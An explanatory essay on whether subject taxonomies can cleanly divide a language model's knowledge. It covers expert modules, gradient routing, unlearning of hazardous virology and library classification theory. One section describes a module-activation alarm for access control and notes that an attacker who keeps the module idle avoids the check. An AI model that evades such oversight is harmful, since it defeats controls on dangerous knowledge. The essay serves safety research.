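# Can a subject taxonomy cleanly divide what a language model knows?

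## The proposal to sort a model's knowledge by subject

A subject taxonomy is a set of subject categories fixed in advance and usually arranged as a tree, such as the classes of a library or the field codes of a preprint archive. Several research groups have tried to build such categories into language models, the programs behind chatbots. They sort the training text by subject and confine what the model learns from each subject to a part of the model reserved for it. A developer could then delete, monitor or study the virology part and leave the rest unchanged. The plan rests on the assumption that knowledge can be separated along the boundaries people have drawn between subjects.

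### Training and the mixture-of-experts layer

A language model works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Its parameters are the numbers that determine those probabilities, and a large model has hundreds of billions of them. They start out random. During training, the model processes real text, and at each position the training program computes a loss, −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Using natural logarithms, the loss is 0 if *p* was 1 and about 6.9 nats if *p* was one in a thousand. The program then works backwards through the model to compute the gradient, which is how steeply the loss would rise or fall if each parameter changed a little. It adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, then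 moves on to the next batch of text.

Nothing in this procedure refers to subjects, and a sentence about influenza adjusts the same parameters as a sentence about contract law. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes the result as entanglement, meaning that any parameter may be influenced by several sources and ordinary training keeps no record of what each source contributed. As a result, nobody can simply remove the knowledge of virology from a finished model.

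Many of the largest open models have a design that looks more promising for sorting knowledge by subject. The usual language model is a stack of blocks, each containing a feed-forward network that processes one token position at a time. In most of its blocks, a mixture-of-experts model (MoE) replaces that network with many smaller ones, called experts. *When Are Experts Misrouted?* (2026) describes the standard router as a single linear map that turns the model's internal representation of a token into one score per expert. The layer runs only the *k* experts with the highest scores and adds up their outputs, weighted by the rescaled scores. In DeepSeek V3, an example given by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, each MoE layer has 256 experts, of which the router picks eight for each token, plus a shared expert that always runs. The model therefore uses only 37 billion of its 671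 billion parameters for each token. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from November 2026, uses 104 billion out of 2.8 trillion, according to Raschka's *Percent Active Parameters per Token*.

The name "expert" is misleading, because no engineer assigns a subject such as chemistry to a particular expert. The router learns from the same loss as the rest of the model. Developers chose the design because it adds capacity without adding much computation per token. Still, an MoE layer provides half of what the proposal needs, since it contains separate parts that can each be switched on or off.

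### Label, confine, then remove, watch or read

In each version of the proposal, a person, a classifier or the document's source gives each training document a domain label, meaning a subject category. The label determines which parameters may learn from that document, so after training the developer knows where the subject's knowledge ought to be. In 2021, Gururangan and colleagues reserved one expert in each layer for each domain of text. By switching off a domain's experts, they approximated a model that had never been trained on that domain. Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) generalized the idea in *Gradient Routing* by using a mask, chosen according to the data, to block or weaken the gradient to particular parts of the network. Alex Turner, who supervised that work, described the strategy in a talk of the same name as letting the learning happen and controlling where it happens.

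The developer's next step depends on the purpose. The most obvious purpose is unlearning, which means changing a model so that it no longer has certain knowledge. Here the developer only has to switch off or delete the reserved parameters, which is called ablation. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) want to give a vetted laboratory a model with its virology knowledge intact and give everyone else the same model without that knowledge. The established method is data filtering, which leaves a subject's documents out of training. It works, but every combination of permitted subjects needs its own training run.

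The same kind of module could also be used for oversight. In *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma*, Wybitul (2025) imagines a model with one small expert module per sensitive category. When a user asks about virology, the virology module activates, and a mechanism outside the model detects this and checks whether the user has clearance. An attacker who kept the module from activating would avoid the check but also lose access to the module's knowledge. The scheme is entirely theoretical, as Wybitul says.

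The remaining purpose is interpretability, the attempt to understand a model's inner workings. *Selective modularity*, a 2025 research agenda by members of the gradient-routing team, calls this purpose "targeted transparency". If everything the model uses for a task sits in one region, a researcher has far less of the network to search.

Later work varies both the units of knowledge being sorted and where the model stores them. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserve some neurons and attention heads for a single subject. Ghosal and colleagues treat each of about six million Wikipedia articles as a separate source. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) moves hazardous knowledge in existing MoE models into added experts that a developer can remove. These remain research systems. Roland and colleagues note that nobody has applied their method to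 Anthropic's production models, although Anthropic collaborated on it.

### Why human subjects looked like good places to cut

The case for using human subject divisions rests largely on an intuition about language. In the LessWrong discussion of *Gradient Routing*, one of the researchers said that image models had been hard to split because they rely strongly on features that many classes share (a handwritten 3 looks much like an 8), which made the split a "highly unnatural" target. A commenter agreed about shapes but expected text to behave differently. Where people already divide their labour, as they do between software, biology and creative writing, the commenter thought that the subjects would share some grammar and structure but diverge one level of abstraction higher. This was a hunch, and the commenter was not sure that a good study existed. The commenter also said that removing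 virology while keeping cell biology seemed like the hardest task possible, and that is close to the task safety researchers most want done.

*Selective modularity* appeals to human expertise, which can be surprisingly narrow. For example, a pure mathematician may struggle to learn Python. This shows that a person can have one skill without the other. It is weaker evidence that one subject can be deleted without damaging another, because nobody has removed a mathematician's knowledge of topology and tested whether their knowledge of algebra remained intact.

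Sorting by subject also has practical advantages. Data often comes with subject labels already attached. Roland and colleagues took their virology text from a repository of biomedical literature and part of their nuclear physics text from the US Department of Energy's repository. Regulators have also done some of the sorting. Wybitul points to biosafety levels and to the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, which list precursors as well as finished agents and so show that experts can sometimes break a hazard into components.

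Early results with medicine were also encouraging. Krishna Patel switched off the medical experts of a mixture-of-experts (MoE) model with 1.2 billion parameters. This cut its medical performance to that of a baseline trained with about 250,000 times less computation, while the loss on other text rose by less than 0.02 nats. Patel then asked for funding on the site Manifund, with the former OpenAI researcher Alec Radford as mentor, to isolate chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge in designated experts of an MoE. The proposal, *Expanding proven isolation techniques to high-risk capability domains*, lists incomplete isolation in more complex domains as its most likely failure. That seems the right worry, because separating medicine from everything else is a much coarser division than separating weapons-relevant virology from the rest of biology.

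Another participant in the LessWrong discussion objected that researchers had tried modular training before and that it never caught on, because a single combined model can share its parameters in the best way. *EMO* (2026), which lets groups of experts form without labels, describes routing by predefined domains such as mathematics, biology and code as the "naive approach". It argues that domain labels are ambiguous, hard to obtain and subject to human biases, and that a fixed list makes the model hard to apply to domains that aren't on it.

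### Documents, parameters and abilities

Some of this disagreement comes from running together three things that one might divide.

Anyone can easily divide documents by assigning each one to exactly one group. Ghosal and colleagues assume this when they split their training data into non-overlapping sources. The groups may be arbitrary, and two careful people may disagree about them, but any such assignment is still a partition.

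Parameters are easy to divide for the same reason. Roland and colleagues assign each parameter either to a general core or to one of several disjoint modules, so the division holds by construction. The division doesn't establish what the modules will contain.

However, deciding that two abilities are separate does not make them so. Roland and colleagues define a capability loosely, as the ability to perform a particular type of task. Whether a model can have one such ability without another depends on the tasks and on how the model learned them. For example, Cloud and colleagues trained a small network to compress and redraw images of the handwritten digits 0 to 4. The images are easy to sort by digit, but the compressed code that the network learned was also good enough for redrawing 5 to 9, digits the network had never seen.

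Having a tidy subject taxonomy and a model with one module per subject does not settle whether the model's abilities divide cleanly by subject. A partition of abilities is clean if it passes three tests: its parts cover every ability, they do not overlap, and each can be removed without changing the others.

- **Removal.** With the module for subject *i* switched off, the model behaves like one that never trained on subject *i*.
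- **Preservation.** Switching that module off leaves performance on everything else unchanged.
- **Independence.** Switching off two modules has the effects of switching off each, added together, and no others.

The removal test takes its standard from data filtering, which trains a second model without the subject's documents for comparison. Ghosal and colleagues distinguish three kinds of facts: those that only the removed source contained, those that other sources also contain, and those that a retrained model can infer without having read them. Removal should erase only the facts that the retrained model cannot predict.

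No engineering can resolve the tension between removal and preservation. Read strictly, removal requires the model without its module to match a filtered model in everything it does, and preservation requires it to match the full model on every other subject. Both can hold only if the filtered model was already as good as the full one outside subject *i*, which means that studying *i* never helped with anything else. Where virology papers teach a model some general biology, the developer has to choose which test to fail. Cloud and colleagues concede in a footnote that removing a capability may necessarily harm the capabilities entangled with it, and that their method offers at most a better tradeoff.

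The independence test matters because a module that works well alone may not work well with others. Roland and colleagues found that LoRA adapters, small sets of extra parameters each trained on one subject, degraded performance in every category when all were switched on together.

The purposes have different requirements. Unlearning requires removal that lasts through a little further training. It also requires preservation of the model's other knowledge, since otherwise deleting the whole model would suffice. Independence matters when several modules can be switched on or off. Four modules give sixteen configurations, and a developer who cannot rely on independence has to examine all of them.

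Oversight requires a module to pass the removal test, even though nobody intends to remove anything, because Wybitul's alarm works only if the model cannot answer without the module. If the shared parameters also hold the knowledge, the model can answer a virology question while the virology module is idle. Oversight can tolerate some failure of preservation, but the module must stay inactive on other subjects, which none of the three tests guarantees. A module that activates on recipes, without affecting what the model writes about them, would pass every test above and still cause many false alarms.

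An imperfect division matters least for interpretability. If a module also holds a few stray facts about cookery, the researcher loses some reading time and little more. It is worse if knowledge of the subject sits outside the module, because the researcher will not look there, or if two modules work only in combination.

### One paper on vaccine manufacture

A paper on how to manufacture a vaccine describes growing a virus in cell culture, purifying the product and testing batches for quality, with a fair amount of statistics. Roland and colleagues use vaccine manufacture as their example of dual use, because the knowledge it requires overlaps with the knowledge needed to develop biological weapons.

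The paper first needs a label, and it could reasonably be classed as virology, medicine, immunology or chemical engineering. The choice can determine whether a filter removes it. Shilov and colleagues compare their method with two filters on Wikipedia, a weak one that drops only articles classed as Biology and a strict one that also drops Medicine & Health, Chemistry, and Earth & Environment. An article on vaccine manufacture classed under medicine would pass the weak filter but not the strict one. Their own method has a third option for documents that the classifier is unsure about, leaving them unlabelled and letting them update any parameters. The hope is that absorption then occurs, meaning that unlabelled examples of a subject tend to update the parameters already reserved for it.

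If a document is labelled virology, the label covers everything in it, including the statistics. Rathi and Radford's (2026) results in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* suggest that this is too coarse. When they filtered data to remove medical ability, dropping single tokens reduced that ability as much as dropping whole documents, and did less damage to the abilities they wanted to keep. But smaller units also have problems. For their virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues confined the learning from 20 tokens, including "vaccine", "antibodies" and "cell". They ignored the neighbouring words, so "cell" was treated the same way in a sentence about a solar cell or a prison cell as in one about a cell culture.

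In the method of Roland and colleagues, a virology document always updates the virology module, and it also updates the general parameters with a probability that the developer sets, one half in their experiment on dual-use subjects. A higher probability makes the model better at virology but separates the subjects less cleanly. Some of the vaccine paper's content therefore ends up in the general parameters. If enough of it does, the removal test fails, because the model without its module retains knowledge that a filtered model would lack. A model can also pass the test and still be able to explain the purification method. The method may appear in a hundred papers on other proteins, in which case the filtered model would learn it too, and a model that matched the filtered one perfectly would have the same knowledge.

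Preservation also fails, because switching off one subject's module can remove knowledge that other subjects need. If a purification technique appeared mostly in virology papers during training, the model learned it in the virology module, and switching that module off makes the model worse at questions about manufacturing insulin.

Independence fails if a second paper, labeled immunology, reports the same facts. Switching off either the virology or the immunology module does no visible harm, because the other still supplies the facts, but switching off both loses them completely. Likewise, a model trained without one of the two literatures would still know the facts, while a model trained without both would not. The overlap is in the literature itself, so a better routing method would reproduce it.

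## What classification theory says about dividing knowledge into subjects

A librarian shelving the paper on vaccine manufacture faces much the same choice as a developer labelling it, because a printed volume can go in only one place. Librarians have worked on this problem since the nineteenth century, and philosophers and psychologists have studied closely related ones. Most of their examples are books, plants and furniture, but their work explains why subjects are hard to separate.

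### Ideal and working classifications

In *Sorting Things Out*, Bowker and Star (1999) list three properties of an ideal classification. It applies consistent principles, such as sorting letters by date received. Its categories are mutually exclusive, so every object fits exactly one. It is also complete, so a botanist who finds a new plant names it instead of ignoring it. A clean partition also requires exclusivity and completeness. Their list does not include clean removal, which librarians don't need because taking a book off the shelf does not alter the books beside it.

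Bowker and Star wrote that no working system they had looked at met these requirements, and they doubted that any ever could. One of their main examples is the International Classification of Diseases, which governments use to record causes of death. It sorts diseases by at least four overlapping principles. For one group of lymphomas, its tenth edition uses a compromise between several rival schemes, and some of their terms have no exact equivalent in it. The classification also leaves out diseases that are not statistically significant. Libraries also depart from the ideal when they apply one system to the whole collection and then move the bestsellers to a rental shelf.

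This is a generalization from cases, and exceptions are easy to find. Sorting letters by date is consistent, exclusive and complete. So is sorting rocks by weight into classes of under ten grams, ten to twenty grams, and so on, an example that Hjørland, in *Facet analysis*, quotes from a logic textbook. According to the textbook, this scheme is of little use, except perhaps for working out what the rocks would cost to mail.

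Exclusive categories are easy to make if they need not be informative. John Stuart Mill, whom Hjørland also quotes, wanted scientific classes to support many important general statements about their members. Linnaeus had grouped plants by their numbers of stamens and pistils, which gave clear classes whose members had little else in common. A taxonomy for training data needs classes of Mill's kind. A developer who deletes virology wants to delete a body of related knowledge, and sorting documents by length would not isolate it.

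### Facets and the order of division

Informative categories overlap because a document has many properties at once. The Indian librarian S. R. Ranganathan made this the basis of his Colon Classification in the 1930s. He described each subject by combining terms from several facets, which are independent ways of classifying a document. His five fundamental categories were personality (roughly, the main thing under study), matter, energy (an action or process), space and time. For a book on the manufacture of steel bicycles in India in the 1950s, these would be bicycles, steel, manufacture, India and the 1950s.

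An enumerative system lists every class in advance. A faceted system lists only the components, and the cataloguer combines them to fit each document. According to Hjørland, Ranganathan took inspiration for his faceted system from Meccano, a metal construction toy he had seen in a London shop in 1924.

A tree also needs an order for its facets, because it divides by one property at a time. Its designer must choose this order, which librarians call the citation order. Will (2013), in *Rigorous facet analysis as the basis for constructing knowledge organization systems*, explains that a classification follows such an order when it combines concepts from several facets into one compound subject. A thesaurus can leave the concepts separate for searchers to combine.

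A history collection can be divided by country and then by period, or by period and then by country, and logic does not settle which order to use. The classification theorist Jack Mills, whose work Hjørland discusses, called the choice "extralogical" and thought it rash to declare one order better than all the others. He asked only that no other order be clearly better than the one chosen.

A tree that divides documents by one facet at a time scatters every facet after the first, whatever the order. Take 20 subjects and 5 forms of document: research articles, textbooks, laboratory protocols, patents and news reports. If the tree divides by subject first, all the virology is in one place, but each form, such as laboratory protocols, is spread over 20 branches. Dividing by form first puts the protocols together but spreads each subject over 5 branches. If the tree divides by subject, then form,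 and then by 10 countries, the documents about any one country lie in 20 × 5 = 100 places. In general, each value of a facet appears in as many places as the product of the sizes of all the facets before it.

Librarians call the separated material distributed relatives. The Dewey Decimal Classification's editors regarded no feature of the system as more basic than the fact that "it scatters subjects by discipline" (nineteenth edition, quoted in Hjørland's *Subject (of documents)*). Rice, for example, appears under botany, agriculture and economics. Dewey's alphabetical index lists these places together so that readers can find them all.

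A developer with one module per subject has no such index to the parameters. If the hazardous material turned out to be laboratory protocols, whatever their subject, removing it would mean finding the relevant part of each of the 20 modules.

Information Matters' *Should Classification Get Undisciplined* (2024) argues for classifying by phenomena, meaning the things studied, instead of by disciplines. Readers could then look up how one phenomenon interacts with any other, across disciplines. This would bring the work on rice together, but it would also scatter the economics literature under rice, housing, labour and everything else economists study.

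Scattering is a problem for a single tree, but not for partitions in general. If every document has exactly one subject and one form, the 100 combinations of subject and form are a partition. A developer could also use 25 modules instead of 100, reserving 20 for subjects and 5 for forms. But each document would then train two modules, and switching off one would leave some of what the model learned from that document in the other.

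Ranganathan had a separate device, the phase relation, for works that bring two subjects together. The work may present one subject for people in the other field (statistics for nurses), compare the two, or trace the influence of one on the other. The Colon Classification gives such a work a compound number that represents both subjects.

Phase relations make it hard to partition knowledge by subject, whether or not the subjects form a tree. Giving each pair of subjects its own category lets each document belong to only one category, but the contents of those categories still overlap, and 20 subjects make 190 pairs. A developer who wants to remove virology must then either delete the 19 categories that pair it with another subject, which removes material that other subjects need, or keep them, which leaves virology in the model.

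Hjørland objects that facet analysis relies on logical division and neglects empirical ways of forming classes. Hjørland also draws on Thomas Kuhn, the historian and philosopher of science, to argue that a new theory can change what its terms mean, so a new subject is not always a new combination of old components. The categories have changed too. B. C. Vickery, a British follower of Ranganathan, proposed a longer list of 13 categories for science and technology. Anyone who fixes a taxonomy before training a model takes the same risk that its categories will change.

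### Graded membership and broken inheritance

So far a document has either belonged to a category or not. In the 1970s, psychologists began to doubt that ordinary categories work like that. Eleanor Rosch and Carolyn Mervis (1975), studying what they called family resemblances, asked people to list the attributes of items in categories such as furniture, fruit and vehicles. Few attributes were common to all members of a category. The members that shared the most attributes with the others were also the ones people rated most typical. A chair is a better example of furniture than a telephone is, and people seem to judge both by their likeness to a prototype, a summary of what furniture is usually like.

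A penguin is an atypical bird but still fully a bird, so typicality is different from membership. Some categories also have clearer edges than others. *Feature Integration in Natural Language Concepts*, by Hampton and colleagues, found this when comparing artifacts with biological kinds. If two contrasting categories divided objects neatly, an object's degrees of membership in the two would add up to one. The sum tended to be higher for artifacts, which indicates that the categories overlap, and lower for biological kinds, which indicates a gap between them. Academic subjects are human creations and ideas often move between them, so they probably behave more like artifacts, but the experiment did not involve subjects.

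Graded membership also affects trees. In a tree, everything in a class also belongs to the class above it, so if car seats are chairs and chairs are furniture, car seats must be furniture. Hampton (1982), in *A demonstration of intransitivity in natural categories*, tested whether people accept such inferences.

In the first experiment, 20 students judged whether objects belonged to groups such as chairs, beds and lamps, whether these groups were furniture, and whether the objects themselves were furniture. In 22% of the cases where a student had accepted the group as furniture, the student put the object in the group but denied that it was furniture. Half of the students did this with the car seat. A second experiment with 22 students and eight broader categories gave 21%. All 17 students who accepted birds as a kind of pet agreed that a vulture is a bird but denied that it is a pet. At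 the end, the students rated the general statements again and were as confident of them as before, although they had just gone through the counterexamples.

Hampton wanted to show that inheritance can fail, so the objects were picked to produce failures, and Hampton expected about 25%. These percentages therefore don't estimate how often inheritance fails in everyday thought.

A simpler explanation, that students used a word in two senses, could account for at most about half of the 44 objects on which they disagreed most. A car headlight, for example, may be a "lamp" only in a sense unrelated to furniture. If so, students who avoided the inconsistency should have denied that it was a lamp. Among the consistent answers Hampton counted for these 44 objects, 232 accepted the object in both categories and 230 rejected it from both.

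Hampton thinks people hear "chairs are furniture" as a statement about typical chairs. Chairs resemble furniture because they have legs and stand in homes. Car seats resemble chairs because they have backs and people sit on them. Because these are different features, a car seat may not resemble furniture. The students were not being illogical, and Hampton expected that most would have said no if asked whether *all* chairs are furniture.

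Something similar can happen with subjects. Many people would call the design of a vaccine trial statistics, and statistics a branch of mathematics, but still hesitate to file the trial under mathematics. A taxonomy can stay consistent by requiring that every document in a subject also belong to the broader subjects above it. But if a developer labels documents only at the lowest level and lets software fill in the broader subjects, some of the resulting labels will be ones no reader would have chosen. The developer can avoid this by labeling each level directly or by giving up the tree. Neither change resolves borderline documents, which also occur with a flat list of subjects.

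### Different purposes, different divisions

The philosopher of biology John Dupré has argued since 1981 that there is no single set of true boundaries for science to find. *Disorder* (Dupré, 2025) starts from the claim that classification is always relative to a purpose. Carpenters value cedar because it resists rot and, in some cases, repels moths. The wood they call cedar comes from a relative of the pine in Europe and from a juniper or a cypress in America. A botanist would separate these trees, while a carpenter has good reason to group them, and both are picking out something real about the wood.

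Dupré argues that biologists cannot agree on a single division either. They use more than two dozen species concepts, based variously on ancestry, ecology, physiology or genetics, and there is no reason to expect these always to coincide. This is his reply to the objection that carpenters' categories don't matter because only science aims at the truth.

Dupré calls this view promiscuous realism. It is realism because the categories reflect properties that things actually have. *Promiscuous Realism*, a critique by the philosopher Robert Wilson, quotes Dupré's earlier statement that there are "countless legitimate, objectively grounded" ways of classifying. Wilson was not persuaded, and thought biologists might still integrate the rival species concepts into one.

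The dispute matters less for this question than it may seem. *Aristotle's Pluralistic Realism* contrasts the belief in one true set of non-overlapping kinds with a pluralism that allows a domain to be divided along several axes. Each of those divisions could be exclusive and complete, so pluralism counts against one partition being right for every use but leaves open whether a good partition exists for a given use. Dupré accepts the practical value of a general system that assigns every organism to exactly one species, because people need to store and share observations, but such a system cannot mirror the structure of the living world.

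Hjørland reaches a similar conclusion about documents. Traditional cataloguers look for the subject in the text. The Library of Congress, for example, tells them to assign a heading only to topics that take up at least 20% of a work. A topic that fills 15% of every paper in a field would therefore never get a heading, which is roughly the case for statistics in much of biology.

The alternative is to ask which questions the document could help its users answer. Hjørland imagines a feminist library that buys a book about Napoleon, presumably because it contains something about the women of the time. The library's catalogue should show that, even if a history library would index the same book differently.

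The uses of a document can also change. In 1921 the statistician Ronald Fisher published "Studies in Crop Variation", on grain yields in an English field. It belongs under agriculture, but people now value the series it began for the methods of data analysis that Fisher developed there. Hjørland considers experimental design and sampling far more important labels for it than the one in the title, though a cataloguer in 1921 could hardly have foreseen this.

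In 1968, the library theorist Patrick Wilson went further and concluded that a text's subject is indeterminate. He had tried several ways of determining it, including the author's purpose, the element that dominates for the reader, and a count of the concepts and references. None was sufficient. Hjørland considers this conclusion too defeatist, arguing that a label does not need to match an exact subject within the document, as long as it draws distinctions that matter to users.

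Hjørland's answer seems right for a developer with one clear purpose. A team worried about biological weapons can ask whether a document would help someone make one, without deciding whether it belongs to virology or immunology. But the same modules are also supposed to help with oversight and interpretability, which may need different boundaries. An alarm needs a category that matches what users are allowed to ask, while a researcher may want one that matches a method of reasoning. A library can re-index its books for a new purpose, but a developer would have to retrain the model, or at least the relevant modules.

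### Why subject boundaries could still be useful

Categories with many exceptions can still be good approximations. Herbert Simon gave the classic reason to expect this in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962). He observed that complex systems often consist of subsystems whose parts interact strongly with each other and weakly, but not negligibly, with the rest. He called such systems nearly decomposable.

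Simon gave the example of a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between the rooms, and thin partitions between the cubicles inside each room. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, then after a few hours the cubicles within a room are almost equally warm, but the rooms still differ. After several days the whole building has the same temperature. One can therefore predict what happens in a room over a short period while ignoring the other rooms. Over a long period the other rooms matter, but only through their overall effect, not through the details of each cubicle.

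If knowledge has this structure, most of what a chemist uses comes from chemistry, and dividing knowledge by subject makes sense. A model that stored its knowledge this way would fail the tests for a clean partition, but perhaps only slightly. The definition in *The Architecture of Complexity* does not specify how weak the links between subjects must be for any particular purpose, and some links can be strong even when the average is weak. Suppose that a tenth of a subject's links lead outside it. If they are spread evenly over 19 other subjects, each gets about half a percent of the subject's links. If they are split evenly between two neighbours, each gets 5%, and removing the subject does the most damage to those neighbours, which are the subjects a developer most wants to leave intact.

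Klavans and Boyack (2009), in *Toward a consensus map of science*, compared 20 existing maps of the links between sciences and kept the connections that appeared in at least half of them. The resulting map runs in a circle from mathematics through physics, physical chemistry, engineering, chemistry, the earth sciences, biology, biochemistry, infectious diseases, medicine, health services, brain research and psychology to the humanities and social sciences, then through computer science back to mathematics. It corresponded closely to the 20 originals.

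This is evidence that subjects are more than librarians' habits, because 20 maps would be unlikely to agree so well on which fields are neighbours if the divisions between fields were arbitrary. But the agreement covers only the order of 16 large areas. Knowing that infectious diseases lie between biochemistry and medicine does not establish where one area ends and the next begins.

The map is also evidence against arranging subjects in a tree. Klavans and Boyack obtained a hierarchy stretching from mathematics to the social sciences only by removing the circle's weakest connections, which still appeared in at least half of the maps.

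Some disciplines are more closely linked than others. *Mapping the Backbone of Science* (Boyack, Klavans and Börner, 2005) used citations between journals to examine these links and found that biochemistry was the most interdisciplinary field. Virology is closely related to biochemistry, so a division that works well for separating medicine from law, or physics from literature, could work much less well for isolating virology.

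### Partitions, trees and networks

Two of these arguments apply to every partition of documents that is meant to follow subjects. A document that joins two subjects belongs to both, and a category with graded membership has borderline cases wherever one draws the boundary. Replacing the tree with a flat list or a set of facets does not help with either problem. None of the arguments rules out a partition altogether, since anyone can simply assign each document to one subject.

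Scattering and broken inheritance arise from arranging categories in a tree and largely disappear without one. The arguments from pluralism and purpose are compatible even with a tree, as long as its owner does not claim that it suits every use.

Classification theory is about documents and the people who sort them. A network may organize its knowledge differently, since ordinary training does not use subject categories. For example, epidemics, compound interest and bacterial colonies can all grow exponentially, but librarians shelve books on them far apart. That separation doesn't show whether a model learns exponential growth once and uses it for all three, or learns it separately for each.

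## Measurements of how subjects are assigned and how they change

Any partition of training data by subject depends on its labels. Since the 1960s, researchers have measured how often two people choose the same labels for the same document. By the usual measure, the two people agree on about half of the labels or fewer, although much of the disagreement is about minor topics.

### Agreement between indexers

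An indexer reads a document and gives it subject terms, usually from a fixed vocabulary. Indexing consistency is the extent to which two indexers give the same document the same terms. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva (2011), in *Evaluation of controlled vocabularies by inter-indexer consistency*, give the most common formula for it, which Hooper published in 1965:

consistency = *c* / (*a* + *b* − *c*)

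*a* and *b* are the numbers of terms the two indexers used, and *c* is the number that both used. The denominator is therefore the total number of distinct terms they used.

Suppose two indexers read the paper on vaccine manufacture. One chooses influenza vaccines, virus cultivation, cell culture, protein purification and quality control. The other chooses influenza vaccines, virus cultivation, quality control and biostatistics. They share three of the six different terms they used, so their consistency is 3 / (5 + 4 − 3) = 50%. This measure is strict, since 60% of the first indexer's terms and 75% of the second's were shared.

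Funk and Reid (1983), in *Indexing consistency in MEDLINE*, measured how consistently indexers assign subject terms in MEDLINE, the US National Library of Medicine's database of biomedical articles. The indexers choose terms from a vocabulary called Medical Subject Headings (MeSH). Funk and Reid found 760 articles, from 42 journal issues, that the library had indexed twice, and compared the two sets of terms. The indexers were doing their normal jobs, so being in an experiment could not have made them more careful.

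Mork, Aronson and Demner-Fushman (2017), in *12 years on*, compared these results with those of the Medical Text Indexer, a program that suggests headings to the library's indexers. They checked its suggestions against the indexers' final choices for 673,125 articles.

| Type of heading | Two human indexers (1983) | Program and human indexer (2014) |
|---|---|---|
| Checktags (species, sex, age group and similar) | 74.7% | 62.0% |
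| Places | 56.6% | 41.5% |
| Main headings, such as "Lung" | 48.2% | 35.2% |
| All of these together | 55.4% | 40.9% |

Main headings matter most here because they identify an article's subject. If both indexers use equally many terms, a score of 48.2% means each shares about 65% of their headings with the other. The program's scores may overstate how well it matches indexers' own judgment. By 2014, indexers were consulting its suggestions for 62% of the articles they handled, so their choices were not independent of the program's.

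Agreement also depended on the type of concept. Terms for anatomy, organisms and chemicals were more common than expected in articles with high consistency, while terms for techniques, psychology and health care were more common in those with low consistency. People seem to agree more readily that a paper is about the lung than that it is about a method, which would make cross-cutting concepts such as statistics hard to place.

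MEDLINE is not unusually inconsistent. *A framework for evaluating automatic indexing or classification* (Golub, Soergel and colleagues, 2016) cites a 1984 review by Karen Markey of 57 consistency studies, whose results ranged from 4% to 84%. Only 18 of them found consistency above 50%. Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva put the range at roughly 10% to 60%, but warn that the studies' methods differ too much to simply pool the results.

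People would probably agree on a partition more often than they did in these measurements. MeSH had 27,455 headings in 2015, and two people are much less likely to pick the same term from a list that long than from a list of 20 subjects. A partition also needs only one subject per document, and Golub and colleagues note that indexers tend to choose the same first term for a document's major subject and then diverge as they add more. Funk and Reid found more agreement on central concepts than on peripheral ones. A developer who only wants to separate medicine from law should therefore get far more than 48% agreement. The MeSH figures are more relevant to a narrow category, such as the parts of virology that would help someone build a weapon.

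Soler Monreal and Gil-Leiva tested whether definitions help people assign subjects more consistently. They gave 54 students and nine professional indexers three abstracts and one of three vocabularies: a plain list of terms, a thesaurus that arranged the terms in a hierarchy, or the same thesaurus with a definition for every term. Agreement among the professionals was 55.7% with the plain list, 31.3% with the thesaurus and 23.7% with the definitions. The evidence is thin because only three professionals used each vocabulary, none of them knew it beforehand, and the scoring gave half a point for near matches. The students agreed slightly more with definitions than with the bare thesaurus. Still, nothing in the experiment suggests that adding definitions reliably increases agreement.

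Two indexers can make the same mistake, so agreement between them doesn't show that a label is accurate. *Goals and strategies for the indexing of publication types and study designs* collects direct checks of MEDLINE's labels. For randomized controlled trials, a common and well-defined type of study, human indexers missed about 3% of the articles and wrongly included about 5%. More specific labels were much less accurate. Of the articles under "Overdiagnosis", 26.8% were about something else, such as misdiagnosis or false positive tests. Even "Malus", the genus of the apple, had an error rate of 8%, because some of the articles concerned acronyms or brand names.

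### Documents with several subjects

Golub and colleagues describe indexing as giving a document several terms, typically between 3 and 20, so that people can find it in many ways, whereas classification gives it few classes, typically one, so that similar documents end up together. A partition is a classification, so it leaves out most of what an indexer would have recorded.

MEDLINE's software gave six headings to a Canadian study of influenza vaccination after heart attacks and other cardiovascular events: humans, Canada, cross-sectional studies, human influenza, seasons and vaccination. These cover a disease, a place, a research method and a medical procedure. A librarian who reviewed the record pointed out that it lacked a heading for cardiovascular disease. If a developer could keep only one label, influenza would be a reasonable choice, but everything in the paper about heart patients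 and survey methods would then be classified as influenza.

The number of subjects assigned to a document depends partly on the indexers' threshold for including a topic, which they call exhaustivity. A collection that records every topic discussed at any length will list many more documents under two or more subjects than one that records only the main theme, even if the documents are identical. A count of these documents therefore reflects the cataloguing rules as well as the literature. A developer can reduce the apparent overlap by raising the threshold, but the model will still be trained on the whole paper, including the topics the index omits.

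### Categories that move

Even consistent labels can go out of date. The best-documented case is in *The Strange Case of Eugenics* (Tennis, 2012), which follows the subject of eugenics through a century of the Dewey Decimal Classification.

Eugenics, the supposed science of improving humanity through selective breeding, entered the Dewey Decimal Classification in the seventh edition in 1911. Cataloguers could choose from three numbers, two of them in the sciences, and the subject was classed near genetics in biology until the 1950s. The science numbers then disappeared, and books on eugenics went mainly to history and the social sciences. Tennis describes the change as a move from a biological science to something closer to an ideology akin to racism. Under the current rules, a cataloguer could not class a book on eugenics in the life sciences even if a biologist had written it as biology.

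The editors later reused one of the old numbers, 575.6, for the reproductive parts of plants. A library that adopted the new edition without relabelling its older books now has both subjects on the same shelf. Such a library has lost what Tennis calls collocative integrity, which means that a class keeps bringing together the same kind of document as the scheme changes.

Tennis chose eugenics for its strange history, so the case shows how a category can change but not how often that happens. Anatomy has hardly moved in the Dewey scheme, whose editors generally avoid relocating subjects because libraries would have to reshelve their books. The case does suggest that categories are most at risk when opinions about their subjects change, as they did with eugenics. Hazardous subjects may be less stable than anatomy for a similar reason, since what counts as hazardous depends on current technology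 and politics.

MeSH changes more routinely. It grew from a little over 24,000 headings in the late 2000s to 27,455 in 2015, a net gain of a few hundred a year, which doesn't show how many headings the library renamed, merged or moved. "Overdiagnosis" became a heading only in 2021, though doctors had written about it before then. A developer who collected articles by that heading would miss the earlier ones unless someone had re-indexed them.

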